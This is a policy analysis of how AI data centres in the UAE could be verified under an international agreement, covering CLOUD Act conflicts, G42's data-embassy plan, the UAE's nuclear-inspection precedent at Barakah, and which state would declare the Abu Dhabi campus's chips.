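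### Is there a CLOUD Act agreement?

The CLOUD Act lets the United States lift that barrier for countries that sign an agreement with it. Each side can then serve its own orders on the other's providers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists signed agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia, and negotiations with the European Union. As of May 2026, it did not list the UAE, and there is no other public sign of an agreement.

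The UAE would struggle to qualify. The US attorney general would have to certify that Emirati law gives robust protection to privacy and civil liberties, including free expression and protection from arbitrary arrest. The Emirati authorities' past spying on activists and journalists would count against the UAE. A friendly administration could still try to certify the country, because no court can review the attorney general's decision.

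An agreement would do little to help verification, because orders under it must concern serious crime and name a specific person, account or device. The foreign government also may not issue an order to obtain information for a third government.

### Do data embassies have legal force?

G42 is promoting data embassies as a different way to handle overlapping laws. A data embassy stores one country's data in another country but keeps it under the first country's law. In January 2026 G42 launched a framework called Digital Embassies and an operating model called Greenshield, intended to let governments keep full legal authority over their data and AI systems wherever the computers are. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* describes the plan as part of G42's effort to find customers for its very large data centres.

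A company cannot create this kind of protection by contract, because a contract does not bind the police. G42 says the framework rests on "government-to-government legal constructs" that settle jurisdiction in advance, according to The National (2026). The Emirati government evidently supports the idea, since an assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, endorsed the initiatives. But no Emirati statute appears to give data embassies legal force, and no agreement with a guest country appears to be public. Saudi Arabia had drafted such a law but not enacted it when Semafor reported on the plan. Until the UAE passes a law or ratifies a treaty, a guest government would be relying on Emirati goodwill.

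Even a sound treaty between the UAE and, say, Kenya would not bind an American court. Computer Weekly reports that the model ties jurisdiction to agreements between governments as well as server location. The CLOUD Act instead depends on which company controls the data, wherever it is stored. If Microsoft's staff could retrieve Kenya's files from G42's data centre, an American warrant could reach them. Kenya's best protection would be to hold its own encryption keys and use an operator with no American business.

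Data embassies would also complicate an inspection. Even if the UAE declared an entire building, it might have promised another government not to enter part of it. An inspector would then need that government's consent as well.

### An American order for an Emirati agency's logs

US and UAE law would conflict if American prosecutors demanded logs that Emirati law forbade an American cloud operator in Abu Dhabi to disclose. For example, the prosecutors might suspect someone of using an Emirati government agency's cloud account to train a model for a Chinese weapons maker, and want six months of logs showing who logged in, how many chips each job used and for how long.

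The prosecutors would probably begin by telling the operator to preserve the logs. The operator would have to keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the prosecutors asked again. Justice Department guidance says prosecutors should seek a business customer's data from the customer itself where practical. Here the customer is a foreign government, and asking it might warn the suspect.

They would next apply for a court order. The law does not require them to notify the agency, and a court can forbid the operator to do so. Such a ban would prevent the operator from asking the agency for permission, which is the easiest solution. The CLOUD Act lets providers tell a foreign government about some orders despite a ban, but only if that government has an agreement with the United States.

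The operator could ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. It would have up to three arguments:

- The CLOUD Act created a special motion for conflicts with foreign law, which a provider must file within 14 days. It protects only the laws of countries with an agreement, and it concerns the contents of communications, so it would fail here on both counts.
- A court can change an order for records that is unusually large or would put an undue burden on the provider. Six months of one customer's logs is a modest request, but the operator could argue that the threat of prison for its staff is a burden.
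- Under the older doctrine of comity, American courts give some weight to the laws and interests of other states. The CLOUD Act left this doctrine in place, and the Justice Department expects courts to apply it when no agreement exists.

Comity is the operator's best chance. The court would weigh the two governments' interests, the importance of the logs to the case, the penalties the operator faced and whether the prosecutors could get the information another way. The customer is a foreign state and the logs concern its activity on its own territory, which would count strongly for the operator. The prosecutors would point to the Chinese military link and to the operator's ability to retrieve the logs from the United States.

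A judge's decision might depend largely on whether prosecutors could get the evidence another way. Before the CLOUD Act, governments usually sought evidence abroad through legal assistance treaties or formal letters between courts, and officials complained that both were slow. The United States and the UAE signed a legal assistance treaty in 2022, but it is unclear whether the treaty is in force. A judge might tell prosecutors to try that route first, but this would be less likely if the Emirati authorities had an interest in the result.

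American courts have often enforced their own orders even when foreign law conflicted with them. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had refused to produce records about a company suspected of helping to finance North Korea. The banks had argued that Chinese law forbade them to comply. Prosecutors would have a harder case against an operator in the UAE, because its customer would be a government rather than a company. The operator would still probably lose, at least if the order were narrow.

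If the operator lost its challenge to a US order and still refused to comply, a court could impose contempt fines and raise them until it did. If it complied, American law would protect it from lawsuits in American courts but not from Emirati prosecutors. Someone in Seattle could copy the logs without help from anyone in Abu Dhabi, but Emirati police could still arrest the company's employees there, and the company could lose its government contracts or the use of the site.

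Neither government would gain much from letting matters go that far. The Justice Department says it may narrow a request or negotiate to avoid a conflict, and Washington has enough influence in Abu Dhabi to ask for the logs directly. The operator might also have set up its business to avoid the problem. Microsoft and Core42 are partners in Abu Dhabi's government cloud, and if only Core42 could retrieve the logs, Microsoft could truthfully say that it did not control them. The companies have not said publicly how they divide that access.

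### The same request from an international inspector

If an inspector from an international agency asked for the same six months of logs, the operator would have no duty to reply. The Justice Department says American law does not require a provider to obey even a foreign government's order, and an inspector without a state's powers has less authority than a government. No judge would weigh comity, because the request would not be a legal order.

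American law would only partly prevent an operator from giving customer data to foreign inspectors. The relevant chapter of the U.S. Code (2018) bars public cloud providers from voluntarily releasing the contents of customers' files without consent or another exception. It lets them give other customer records to anyone except an American government body, so an operator could hand usage logs to a foreign inspector more freely than to the FBI. Separate rules govern whether inspectors may see controlled technology.

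Emirati law would be the main obstacle to an inspection. Without permission, giving confidential government data to an inspector is as much a crime as giving it to American prosecutors. Complying would expose the operator's employees to prison, while refusing would carry no legal penalty, so its lawyers would advise it to refuse.

The US government appears to have no general power to collect a foreign data centre's usage logs for an international agency. A CLOUD Act order requires a criminal investigation, Section 702 requires a foreign intelligence purpose, and BIS can demand only export records. Congress would have to create such a power. In 1998 it passed a law to let international inspectors into American chemical plants, and a law for data centres abroad could use the CLOUD Act's test to cover any logs that an American operator controls.

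The UAE could remove its own obstacle more quickly. The offence is disclosure without permission, so the government could permit it in writing, either for a single request or for every request under an agreement. It could do this for its own agencies' logs without changing the law. Private customers would probably have to accept disclosure in their contracts, and a foreign government with a data embassy would have to give its own consent.

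## Does the UAE's record on nuclear inspections show that it would accept AI inspections?

In 2009 the UAE promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel on its territory, and it accepted the most demanding inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely carries out. Under those rules it built four reactors at Barakah. This record is good evidence that Abu Dhabi will open a sensitive site to outsiders if it gets something valuable in return. It is weaker evidence that Abu Dhabi would accept AI inspections, mainly because AI inspectors might need to know who uses the data centres, whereas nuclear inspectors don't need to know who uses a reactor's electricity.

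### The 2009 agreement

American companies can sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have a "123 agreement" with Washington, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Washington has negotiated these agreements with 50 countries, according to The National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The UAE's agreement is unusually strict about enrichment and reprocessing, two activities that can lead to a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which also works in weapons, from used fuel.

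The UAE announced in a March 2008 policy paper that it would buy its nuclear fuel abroad and would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, signed a first version of the nuclear cooperation agreement on 15 January 2009. The two governments then reopened the text, mainly to make the Emirati policy legally binding. They signed the new version on 21 May, and it entered into force on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

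The full text is in U.S. Congress' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). Article 7 bars the UAE from having any plant for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production or plutonium fuel on its territory. No American partner had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type before, and supporters call it the "gold standard". Several less famous clauses matter as much for a comparison with AI:

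- Article 9 forbids any military use of what the Americans supply, except that the ordinary grid may power a military base.
- Article 10 requires IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in the UAE, whoever supplied the equipment.
- Article 13 lets Washington demand its equipment and material back after a serious breach, at fair market value.
- Article 17 sets a term of 30 years but keeps the main controls in force for as long as the equipment or material stays in the country.

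A minute attached to the agreement would let American officials review the design of Emirati facilities, require records and install monitoring devices if the IAEA stopped inspecting. People chosen by Washington would have access to "all places and data" needed to account for the material. The UAE could send its own officials to accompany them, but could not unreasonably reject Washington's choices. The AI arrangements that have been made public give Washington no comparable rights.

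According to the Arms Control Association, critics complained in 2009 that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers such as France. On a plain reading, Article 7 forbids the activity no matter who helps. But only the United States could enforce the ban, by ending cooperation and asking for its equipment back. If the UAE built an enrichment plant with another country's help, it would break its promise to the United States but perhaps no promise to anyone else.

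### What the inspectors may do

The UAE's basic safeguards agreement dates from 15 December 2002 and has been in force since 9 October 2003, according to the IAEA. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has such an agreement. Under these agreements, inspectors check the state's reports on its nuclear material and plant designs by auditing records, measuring the material and installing cameras and seals.

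This system works well for what a state declares, but in 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly on a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA's remedy was the Additional Protocol, whose model text it approved in 1997. The UAE signed its own protocol on 8 April 2009, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and IAEA sign Additional Protocol to Safeguards Agreement* (2009). That was six weeks before the final agreement with Washington, and the protocol took effect on 20 December 2010. When a state with a safeguards agreement like the UAE's signs a protocol, it has to accept every measure in the model.

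The protocol extends what the state must declare beyond nuclear material to fuel-cycle research, uranium mines, the manufacture and export of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to see these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on a nuclear site and want to see another building there. They can also ask to visit places the state has never declared, which is why the Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner* describes the protocol as allowing "snap inspections".

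Environmental sampling gives the visits much of their value. An inspector wipes a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium. A few particles can show that someone enriched uranium in a room years earlier, even if the machines are gone.

Managed access lets the state protect commercial or security-sensitive information by covering equipment, switching off screens or restricting the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came with. For AI this may be the most useful of the four measures, because the UAE has accepted that a site can hold secrets and still admit inspectors. A cloud company could ask for the same protection for model weights and customers' files.

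The IAEA also published the protocol in January 2011, as an addendum to its *Agreement Between the United Arab Emirates and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Any government can therefore check the UAE's obligations to inspectors, which is impossible with the Microsoft–G42 agreement or the security terms for the campus.

### Inspections at Barakah

The UAE was not subject to full inspections at first because it had a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most reporting and inspection for states with almost no nuclear material. The 2009 agreement required the UAE to end the protocol before Washington licensed any nuclear exports under the agreement. The protocol stopped operating on 16 February 2017, according to the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the United Arab Emirates*, but it was not formally rescinded until 6 September 2021, after Barakah's first reactor had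 started. The delay probably did not limit inspections, because the protocol was no longer in effect.

Power reactors like those at Barakah are among the easier nuclear plants to inspect. Their fuel comes in large, individually numbered assemblies, which stay sealed inside the reactor for a year or more between refuellings. Inspectors concentrate on the refuellings, when workers move used fuel into a pool. They count the assemblies, check the seals and review footage from cameras over the pool. Used fuel is too radioactive to remove secretly, and the UAE has no plant that could extract plutonium from it.

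The UAE's nuclear regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, keeps eight inspectors permanently at the Barakah plant, according to WAM's *FANR Director-General visits Barakah Nuclear Power Plant, highlights continuous regulatory oversight* (2026). Their work includes safeguards, but they answer to the Emirati state and cannot replace the IAEA, though they do give it a competent counterpart. The UAE has no such body for AI compute, although its new AI and data authority could grow into the role.

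The UAE and the IAEA appear to have had no public dispute over access since the first reactor at Barakah started in 2020. This is a decent record, but it is short and the case was an easy one. The IAEA publishes conclusions about whole countries and keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, so outsiders cannot read what its inspectors found there. A state that declared its data centres to an international body might want the same arrangement, in which case rival governments would see the body's conclusions but not the reports behind them.

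The UAE also invited outside experts after an attack during the war. On 17 May 2026 a drone hit a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, starting a fire and cutting off the third reactor's external power supply. The government asked the IAEA to send experts, who visited from 12 to 20 October, according to Gulf News' *IAEA commends UAE emergency response at Barakah plant* (2026). They judged the response effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026), and recommended making critical infrastructure more resilient.

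This was a safety mission, unrelated to counting fuel. The UAE chose to invite the experts and could expect some praise from them. Still, it let foreigners study a power station's weak points during a war, which is some evidence against the idea that Iranian attacks make any inspection unthinkable. But Barakah's location was never secret, whereas Emirati officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data centres.

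### Why the UAE agreed

The UAE got a nuclear industry. Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, its foreign minister, said that the agreement would give the country access to "significant capabilities and experience", according to NucNet's *UAE and US Sign 123 Agreement on Nuclear Energy*. Washington also promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. The UAE then gave the contract for all four reactors to South Korea's KEPCO rather than an American company, but the agreement still helped because the Korean design derived from American technology.

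The UAE also gave up little by renouncing enrichment and reprocessing. Rice described both as expensive and dangerous, and a country with four reactors would struggle to recover the cost of its own enrichment plant. The UAE had no such plant to close or scientists to dismiss.

Reputation was another motive. The UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009) presents the agreement as part of a "new global gold standard". Stein (2009), in *US-UAE Nuclear Cooperation*, lists concerns about the country's human rights record, lax export controls and relationship with Iran, but thought that the renunciation and the promise of openness would outweigh them in Congress. Fifteen years later, G42's break with Huawei answered American doubts about China in much the same way, but the company never let outsiders verify the break to a comparable standard.

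The UAE also protected itself against being the only country to accept such terms. In the minute, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable" than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states later got a better deal, the UAE could ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement.

### The Saudi agreement

That clause may soon matter, because the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement on 22 July 2026 with much looser terms than the Emirati one. President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. Both agreements run for 30 years.

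| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned | Possible after a two-year joint study, up to 5 per cent at first |
| Additional Protocol | Required before American exports | Not required |
| Safeguards under the agreement | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities | A bilateral arrangement covering only installations under the agreement |
| Secrecy | Text and minute published | Text published, two side letters classified |

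AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) is the source for the restriction to certain installations. Saudi Arabia's ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA would still cover nuclear material elsewhere in the kingdom, but inspectors would lack the wider access they have in the UAE.

Supporters say the final text is better than early reports suggested. According to War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026), the joint study must weigh proliferation risk as well as economics, and it covers conversion, the step before enrichment. Jennifer Gordon argues in the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal* that Saudi Arabia would otherwise have turned to Russia or China. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory.

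Opponents point out that Saudi leaders have promised to seek nuclear weapons if Iran gets them. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment from September, which found that Riyadh had not ruled out such weapons. It adds that later reviews could raise the limit on enrichment to 20 per cent. Gordon says American companies could run any enrichment plant as a "black box", so the Saudis would host the machines without learning how to build them. Washington relies on a similar idea in Abu Dhabi, where American companies run chips on Emirati land.

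In early December the Senate was about to vote on a resolution to block the agreement. Congressional aides expected a close vote but doubted that Congress could override a veto, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. Unless both chambers voted to stop it, the agreement could take effect after 14 December. Trump has said that he will not finalise it until Saudi Arabia normalises relations with Israel, a condition that is not in the text.

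If the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal takes effect, the UAE would have a good case for using its equal-terms clause. A nonproliferation expert says in Homeland Security Newswire's *U.S.‑Saudi Nuclear Deal Invites Proliferation Risks … Unless Safeguards Are Written In* (2026) that the UAE has the right to renegotiate. The 2009 text gives it less than that. Washington must give the UAE details and consult it, and both governments must agree to any change. A headline on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat said the UAE was already threatening to dismantle the gold standard, but the article left open whether it would do so. No Emirati request to renegotiate appears to be public.

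The renunciation of enrichment is therefore easier to undo than the inspections. Washington and Abu Dhabi could amend Article 7 between them, but not the Additional Protocol, which is an agreement with the IAEA. Any Emirati enrichment plant would be subject to short-notice visits. But the Saudi deal shows that Washington will relax a standard when it wants a partner badly enough. It did something similar for AI in July 2026, when it dropped the licence requirement for G42 during the Iran war.

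### How far the precedent applies to AI

The nuclear texts were not written with computing in mind, so what they suggest about data centres is inference.

| | Nuclear power | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| American leverage | Strong, although other countries also sell reactors | Stronger, because no rival matches Nvidia's best chips |
| When the UAE accepted terms | Before it ordered a reactor | After chips had arrived, and no international inspection terms are public |
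| Sites | One plant in a known place | A few large buildings now, perhaps more and better hidden later |
| Operator | An Emirati state company | American companies and G42 |
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | No agreed unit |
| Inspectorate | The IAEA, founded in 1957 | None |

Washington used its nuclear leverage at the right moment, requiring the UAE to bring the Additional Protocol into force before American exports could begin under the 2009 agreement. With chips, the exports came first, and no one has reported that Washington asked for international inspection in return. The closest equivalent to its leverage in 2009 is the decision on licence-free access in April 2027, which affects only G42 and Core42.

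The UAE seems to want status much as it did when it negotiated the nuclear agreement. Yousef Al Otaiba, who signed that agreement as ambassador in Washington, still held the post in 2025, when he set out the security rules for AI. Core42 now describes its own chip controls as "gold standard", the phrase diplomats used for the nuclear agreement in 2009. The nuclear commitment began as a voluntary policy and became a signed obligation within 14 months. G42's monitoring system is also voluntary, and it could become a signed obligation too if Washington made it a condition of something the UAE wanted.

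Article 7 may not show much, because it is often easy for a country to promise not to do something it had no plans to do. The UAE does want a large AI industry and has built part of one, so its nuclear record is little evidence of whether it would sign an AI agreement that capped the size of training runs or banned some kinds of model.

But the objection does not apply to the inspections. The UAE wanted reactors at least as much as it now wants data centres, and it accepted inspections as a condition of getting them. The precedent is encouraging on the narrower question of whether the UAE would let outsiders carry out counts and checks in an industry it values.

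The harder difference is that inspectors might need to check what AI computing power is used for. Barakah sells electricity to the grid, and the 2009 agreement expressly treats power for a military base as harmless, but the use of AI computing power matters. Counting chips would resemble counting fuel assemblies, while enforcing limits on certain uses would require inspectors to examine the records of banks, ministries and foreign companies. Many of those customers would have no say in whether the UAE admitted inspectors, and some would have chosen G42 because it promised them control over their own data.

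When the UAE signed its safeguards agreement in 2002, it joined an established system with a standard text, trained inspectors and more than a hundred other members. AI has no inspectorate, so the UAE might have to trust an untested body and be among the first countries to accept its inspections. It could also reasonably ask why American data centres were not under the same rules. The United States has long accepted some IAEA safeguards on its own civilian nuclear plants, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require this of nuclear-weapon states.

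The UAE would probably ask for equal treatment again, this time for terms equal to those for the Saudi AI company Humain. After the Saudi nuclear agreement, it might well want a stronger guarantee than a right to be consulted.

The Emirati armed forces would be the hardest case. The nuclear agreement kept military work out of the plants, so IAEA inspectors at Barakah have no military secrets to avoid. But the July 2026 rule lets the armed forces receive advanced chips without a licence. Nothing in the UAE's nuclear record suggests that it would open a military computing site to foreigners.

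## Which state would have to declare the campus under an AI agreement?

The UAE declares the Barakah reactors to the IAEA, and no other state could reasonably claim that responsibility, because the plant is on Emirati land and an Emirati state company runs it. The Abu Dhabi campus is also on Emirati land, but American companies are due to run most of the machines, and none of the partners has said who will own the chips in the first cluster. If an agreement only required each state to declare its data centres, the US and the UAE could disagree in good faith about which of them should declare the campus's chips, which could number up to 2.6 million.

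### Possible rules

Negotiators could require the state where a data centre stands to declare it. A building's location is hard to dispute, and the government making the declaration could also let inspectors in. But a host government may know little about the machines in a foreign company's data centre. Developers could also avoid the requirement by building in a country that had not joined the agreement.

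If the operator's home state had to declare the campus, an American company would find it harder to avoid declaration by building abroad. The operator's engineers know what they are running, and its government can punish a false report. However, the company's owners could get around the rule by changing its nationality.

The duty could instead fall on the chip owner's home state. Owners hold the purchase records and can usually decide who gets the chips next. But ownership is easy to rearrange on paper. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that Core42 secured $550 million in financing from HSBC, a British bank. If a lender in a deal of that kind took legal title to the chips, Britain could have to declare chips in Abu Dhabi over which British officials had no power.

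The United States could also take on the duty to declare the campus, as the state that licensed the chips. A licence file lists the recipient and the type and number of chips. Since July 2026, however, the main buyers in the UAE have not needed licences.

Finally, the host and home states could both report the same site, so that an inspectorate could compare the two reports. The IAEA already does this with nuclear material that crosses a border, because the sending and receiving states each report the shipment. Under the Additional Protocol, a state also reports its exports of certain nuclear equipment, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm them. Requiring both reports takes more work, and it helps only if both states have joined the agreement.

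### What draft agreements and treaties require

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a complete draft treaty. The institute is an American organisation that thinks AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban large training runs and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring.

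States would have to declare any cluster with at least the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. By the draft's measure, one GB300 rack has about 17 times that, so almost every AI installation in the UAE would count. Each state would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them.

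Each state would be responsible for the clusters "within their jurisdiction", but the draft does not define jurisdiction. In international law a state has jurisdiction over its territory and, for many purposes, over its own companies abroad, so both the UAE and the United States could have jurisdiction over Microsoft's data halls in the UAE. Other passages suggest that location decides. Under the appendix on finding chips, each country is to locate the clusters within its borders, and the state where a suspected site stands must grant access to it. The articles on chips do not specify who registers a cluster that one member's company runs in another member's country.

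The draft is clearer about activities than about buildings. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second remotely operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop any banned research activity within its reach.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), takes some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both apply beyond a state's borders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to requiring declarations from both the host state and the state that owns or controls the weapons. A state must declare in detail the chemical weapons that it owns or that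 are in any place under its jurisdiction or control. It must also report any chemical weapons on its territory that another state owns and controls.

Under the convention's approach, the UAE would report that the campus contains American-run halls, and the United States would supply the inventory. The comparison is imperfect because the convention's clause concerns one government's weapons on another's territory, whereas the American halls belong to companies.

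Scher and colleagues sketch a path to the treaty in stages. In the second, the United States and China exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries could volunteer some figures but would not have to, so a strict territory rule could leave out the whole campus. China would have good reason to object, since American companies could build several gigawatts of capacity there without the United States or the UAE declaring it.

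### The classes in the July 2026 rule

The export rule sorts recipients in the UAE into four groups, which differ in how many states could plausibly declare their machines.

| Class | State of the territory | Operator's home state | Licence file in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | UAE | UAE, if the agency runs its own machines | Not for new chips |
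| G42 and Core42 | UAE | UAE, unless they become American | Only for chips licensed before the rule |
| The eight American companies and their subsidiaries | UAE | United States | Only for chips licensed before the rule |
| Everyone else | UAE | Any state | Yes |

The last class includes Mubadala, the Emirati sovereign fund, and Together AI, a San Francisco company. Khan (2026), in *Mubadala ties up with US firm Together AI for UAE investment opportunities*, reports that they are exploring AI infrastructure in the UAE together. If they built a data centre, they would need a licence for the best chips, because Together AI is not one of the eight American companies and the exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations such as Mubadala. The site would have an Emirati host, perhaps an American operator, and owners from both countries.

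Only the UAE could plausibly declare the agencies' own machines, which makes them the hardest to check. No American company runs them, and since July the agencies have not had to apply to the US government for chips.

### Five gigawatts under each rule

An unconfirmed annual chip allowance reported in May 2025 would have given 80 per cent of the chips to American companies and 20 per cent to G42. The reported split covers chips for the whole country. Applying it to the power used by the campus, if G42 completes it and tenants fill all five gigawatts, assumes that every chip draws the same power and that the campus gets the same mix as the country. It also leaves nothing for government agencies or licensed buyers.

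On those assumptions, and with the GB300 figures used earlier, the shares are:

5 GW × 0.8 = 4 GW for American companies, or at most about 2.06 million chips

5 GW × 0.2 = 1 GW for G42, or at most about 0.51 million chips

The table gives the gigawatts that each state would declare in three situations.

| Rule | Each company runs its own chips | American companies run G42's chips | G42 becomes American |
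|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | UAE 5, US 0 | UAE 5, US 0 | UAE 5, US 0 |
| Operator's home state | UAE 1, US 4 | UAE 0, US 5 | UAE 0, US 5 |
| Owner's state | UAE 1, US 4 | UAE 1, US 4 | UAE 0, US 5 |
| State that licensed the chips | Nearly all missed | Nearly all missed | Nearly all missed |
| Host and home states both declare | UAE 5, US 4 | UAE 5, US 5 | UAE 5, US 5 |

The second situation may apply to Stargate UAE, which at one gigawatt is as large as G42's whole share in this example. If G42 owns those chips, as Epoch AI thinks likely, and OpenAI and Oracle run them, the operator rule and the owner rule give different answers. If an agreement didn't specify which rule to use, the UAE could say that the operators' government should report the cluster, Washington could say that the owner's government should, and half a million chips would go undeclared.

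The licensing rule fails because the United States no longer requires the licences it depends on. The United States would declare only older deliveries, such as the 35,000 chips it approved for G42 in 2025, which need about 0.07 gigawatts of power. Negotiators could widen the rule to cover every chip subject to American export law, but the United States would then be responsible for Nvidia hardware in dozens of countries, much of it in buildings it cannot enter.

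When both states declare the campus, their totals add up to nine gigawatts in the first situation and ten in the others, although the campus has only five. The inspectorate can avoid double counting by matching the two lists instead of adding them, but both governments would need to use the same identifier for each building. If a hall appeared on only one list, the inspectorate would also have an obvious reason to ask about it.

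### If G42's nationality changed

The table's last column assumes that everyone agrees G42 has become American, which may not happen. If G42 registered in an American state while Sheikh Tahnoon kept control, the United States would have to declare its gigawatt under a test based on registration, but the UAE would have to declare it under a test based on ultimate control.

American export law already has a way to deal with this. According to the Federal Register, BIS applies its chip controls to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or whose ultimate parent is based there, wherever the companies operate. If an agreement applied both tests to operators, G42's gigawatt could be declared twice but would not go undeclared.

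A home-state rule would also change which state declares G42's sites outside the Emirates. When G42 announced its November 2025 chip approval, it listed AI infrastructure in Abu Dhabi, France, California, Minnesota, Texas and New York. Under that rule, the UAE would have to declare all of it, including Core42's Lake Mariner site and a 20-megawatt lease that EnterpriseAM says the company signed in Minneapolis. If G42 became American, the United States would have to declare the French site instead. Under a territory rule, a sale of G42's shares would change nothing because no chips would have moved.

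This stability is the best reason to make the host state's declaration the main one. A second report from the operator's home state could supply information the host does not have.

### Rented halls and rented chips

Most rules would easily cover a hall that an American company rents from Khazna and fills with its own chips. The UAE would declare the hall because it is the host state, and the United States would declare it because the operator and owner is American. The agreement would only need to make clear that "owner" means the owner of the chips, since Khazna may own the building.

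The two governments would have different information about the hall, which makes their reports worth comparing. Khazna and the state power companies know how much electricity it uses, while the tenant knows how many chips it has. Suppose the United States declared 40,000 GB300s there:

40,000 chips ÷ 72 per rack ≈ 556 racks

556 racks × 175 kW, including cooling and losses ≈ 97 MW

If Emirati power records showed that the hall was using 150 megawatts, it could hold about 22,000 more chips than the company had reported. But low consumption would not prove that the hall was half empty, because idle chips draw little power.

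Capacity that G42 rents to an American firm is harder to classify. If OpenAI took over a whole cluster and controlled the administrator accounts, it would be the operator and the United States would have to declare the cluster. If OpenAI rented computing time from Core42's cloud, Core42 would remain the operator. The chips and the user would be the same in both cases, so the agreement would have to define the operator by an observable fact, and control of the administrator accounts is probably the best candidate. Companies could divide that control, as OpenAI and Oracle may do, but both of those are American, so the United States would have to declare the cluster either way.

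One building could also hold machines run by several operators. Scher and colleagues count chips in the same place as one cluster, even if different companies run them. A G42 rack and a Microsoft rack in the same hall would therefore be a single cluster with two home states. The UAE could register the whole cluster, while each home government reported its own company's part.

### Customers in other countries

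G42 intends to serve users worldwide from Abu Dhabi, and according to the company, Peng Xiao spoke in January 2026 of reaching billions of people. It would make little sense for those users' governments to declare the chips, because a Kenyan ministry that rents time from Core42 may not know which building its work runs in, and twenty states might declare the same rack.

Training runs are different because a limit on training has to bind whoever orders the run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must report in advance any run above 10²² arithmetic operations by anyone in its jurisdiction. By their figures, 1,000 H100s would reach that total in less than three hours. If a Kenyan company rented that many chips in Abu Dhabi, Kenya would have to report the run and the UAE would have to register the chips. The UAE might also have to report the run, because the computing would happen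 on its territory.

If Kenya had not joined, its companies could still rent chips in member states unless the members forbade it. The inspectorate would monitor those chips for banned training, so the host's register would cover a customer even if its own government reported nothing. The other rules do not guarantee that such a customer would be covered.

A list of computing jobs by country would quickly go out of date, because a job could start in Abu Dhabi and finish in New York on the same day. Core42's Greenshield service runs across sites in North America, Europe and the UAE, according to TRENDS MENA, and G42 says a government's controls stay in place as its work moves between them. A register of chips could stay accurate for the 90 days between updates, because chips move much less often.

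### Sites kept secret for fear of attack

Iran has already released a map that purports to show the first phase of the campus, so the UAE has a good reason to hide later phases, some of which may go inside mountains. A confidential declaration could still include sites that are kept off public maps. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons sites in a classified side agreement.

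In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the inspectorate passes everything it learns to the United States and China, which would include the UAE's list of sites. The UAE would have to trust China not to share the coordinates with Iran. It might prefer to show the list to a few named inspectors in a secure room, or to report the totals first and reveal each location only when an inspection was due. Either option would make it harder for other members to check the list against their own satellite images.

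Moving the campus into several mountain sites could conflict with the draft. Members must not spread chips over so many places that inspectors cannot monitor them, and the inspectorate could order a state to consolidate. Members also promise not to use deliberate concealment against other members' satellites, and a tunnel that protects chips from missiles also hides them from above. The UAE could tell the inspectorate about a tunnel before work began, although that would mean sharing its plans early.

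Complete secrecy would be difficult anyway. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to find sites with more than 10,000 H100s by their size, heat or electrical equipment. Builders can bury power lines, but the digging would be visible. If the UAE left a large site off its list to protect it from Iran, other governments might well find it, and the omission would look like cheating.

### What each state could truthfully declare

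A government should declare only what it can find out. The two governments probably differ widely in how much they know about the items in the draft's register and about how the chips are used.

| Item | UAE | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Location and power supply | Every large site, through the state power companies | Sites that American companies run, and others through satellites and intelligence |
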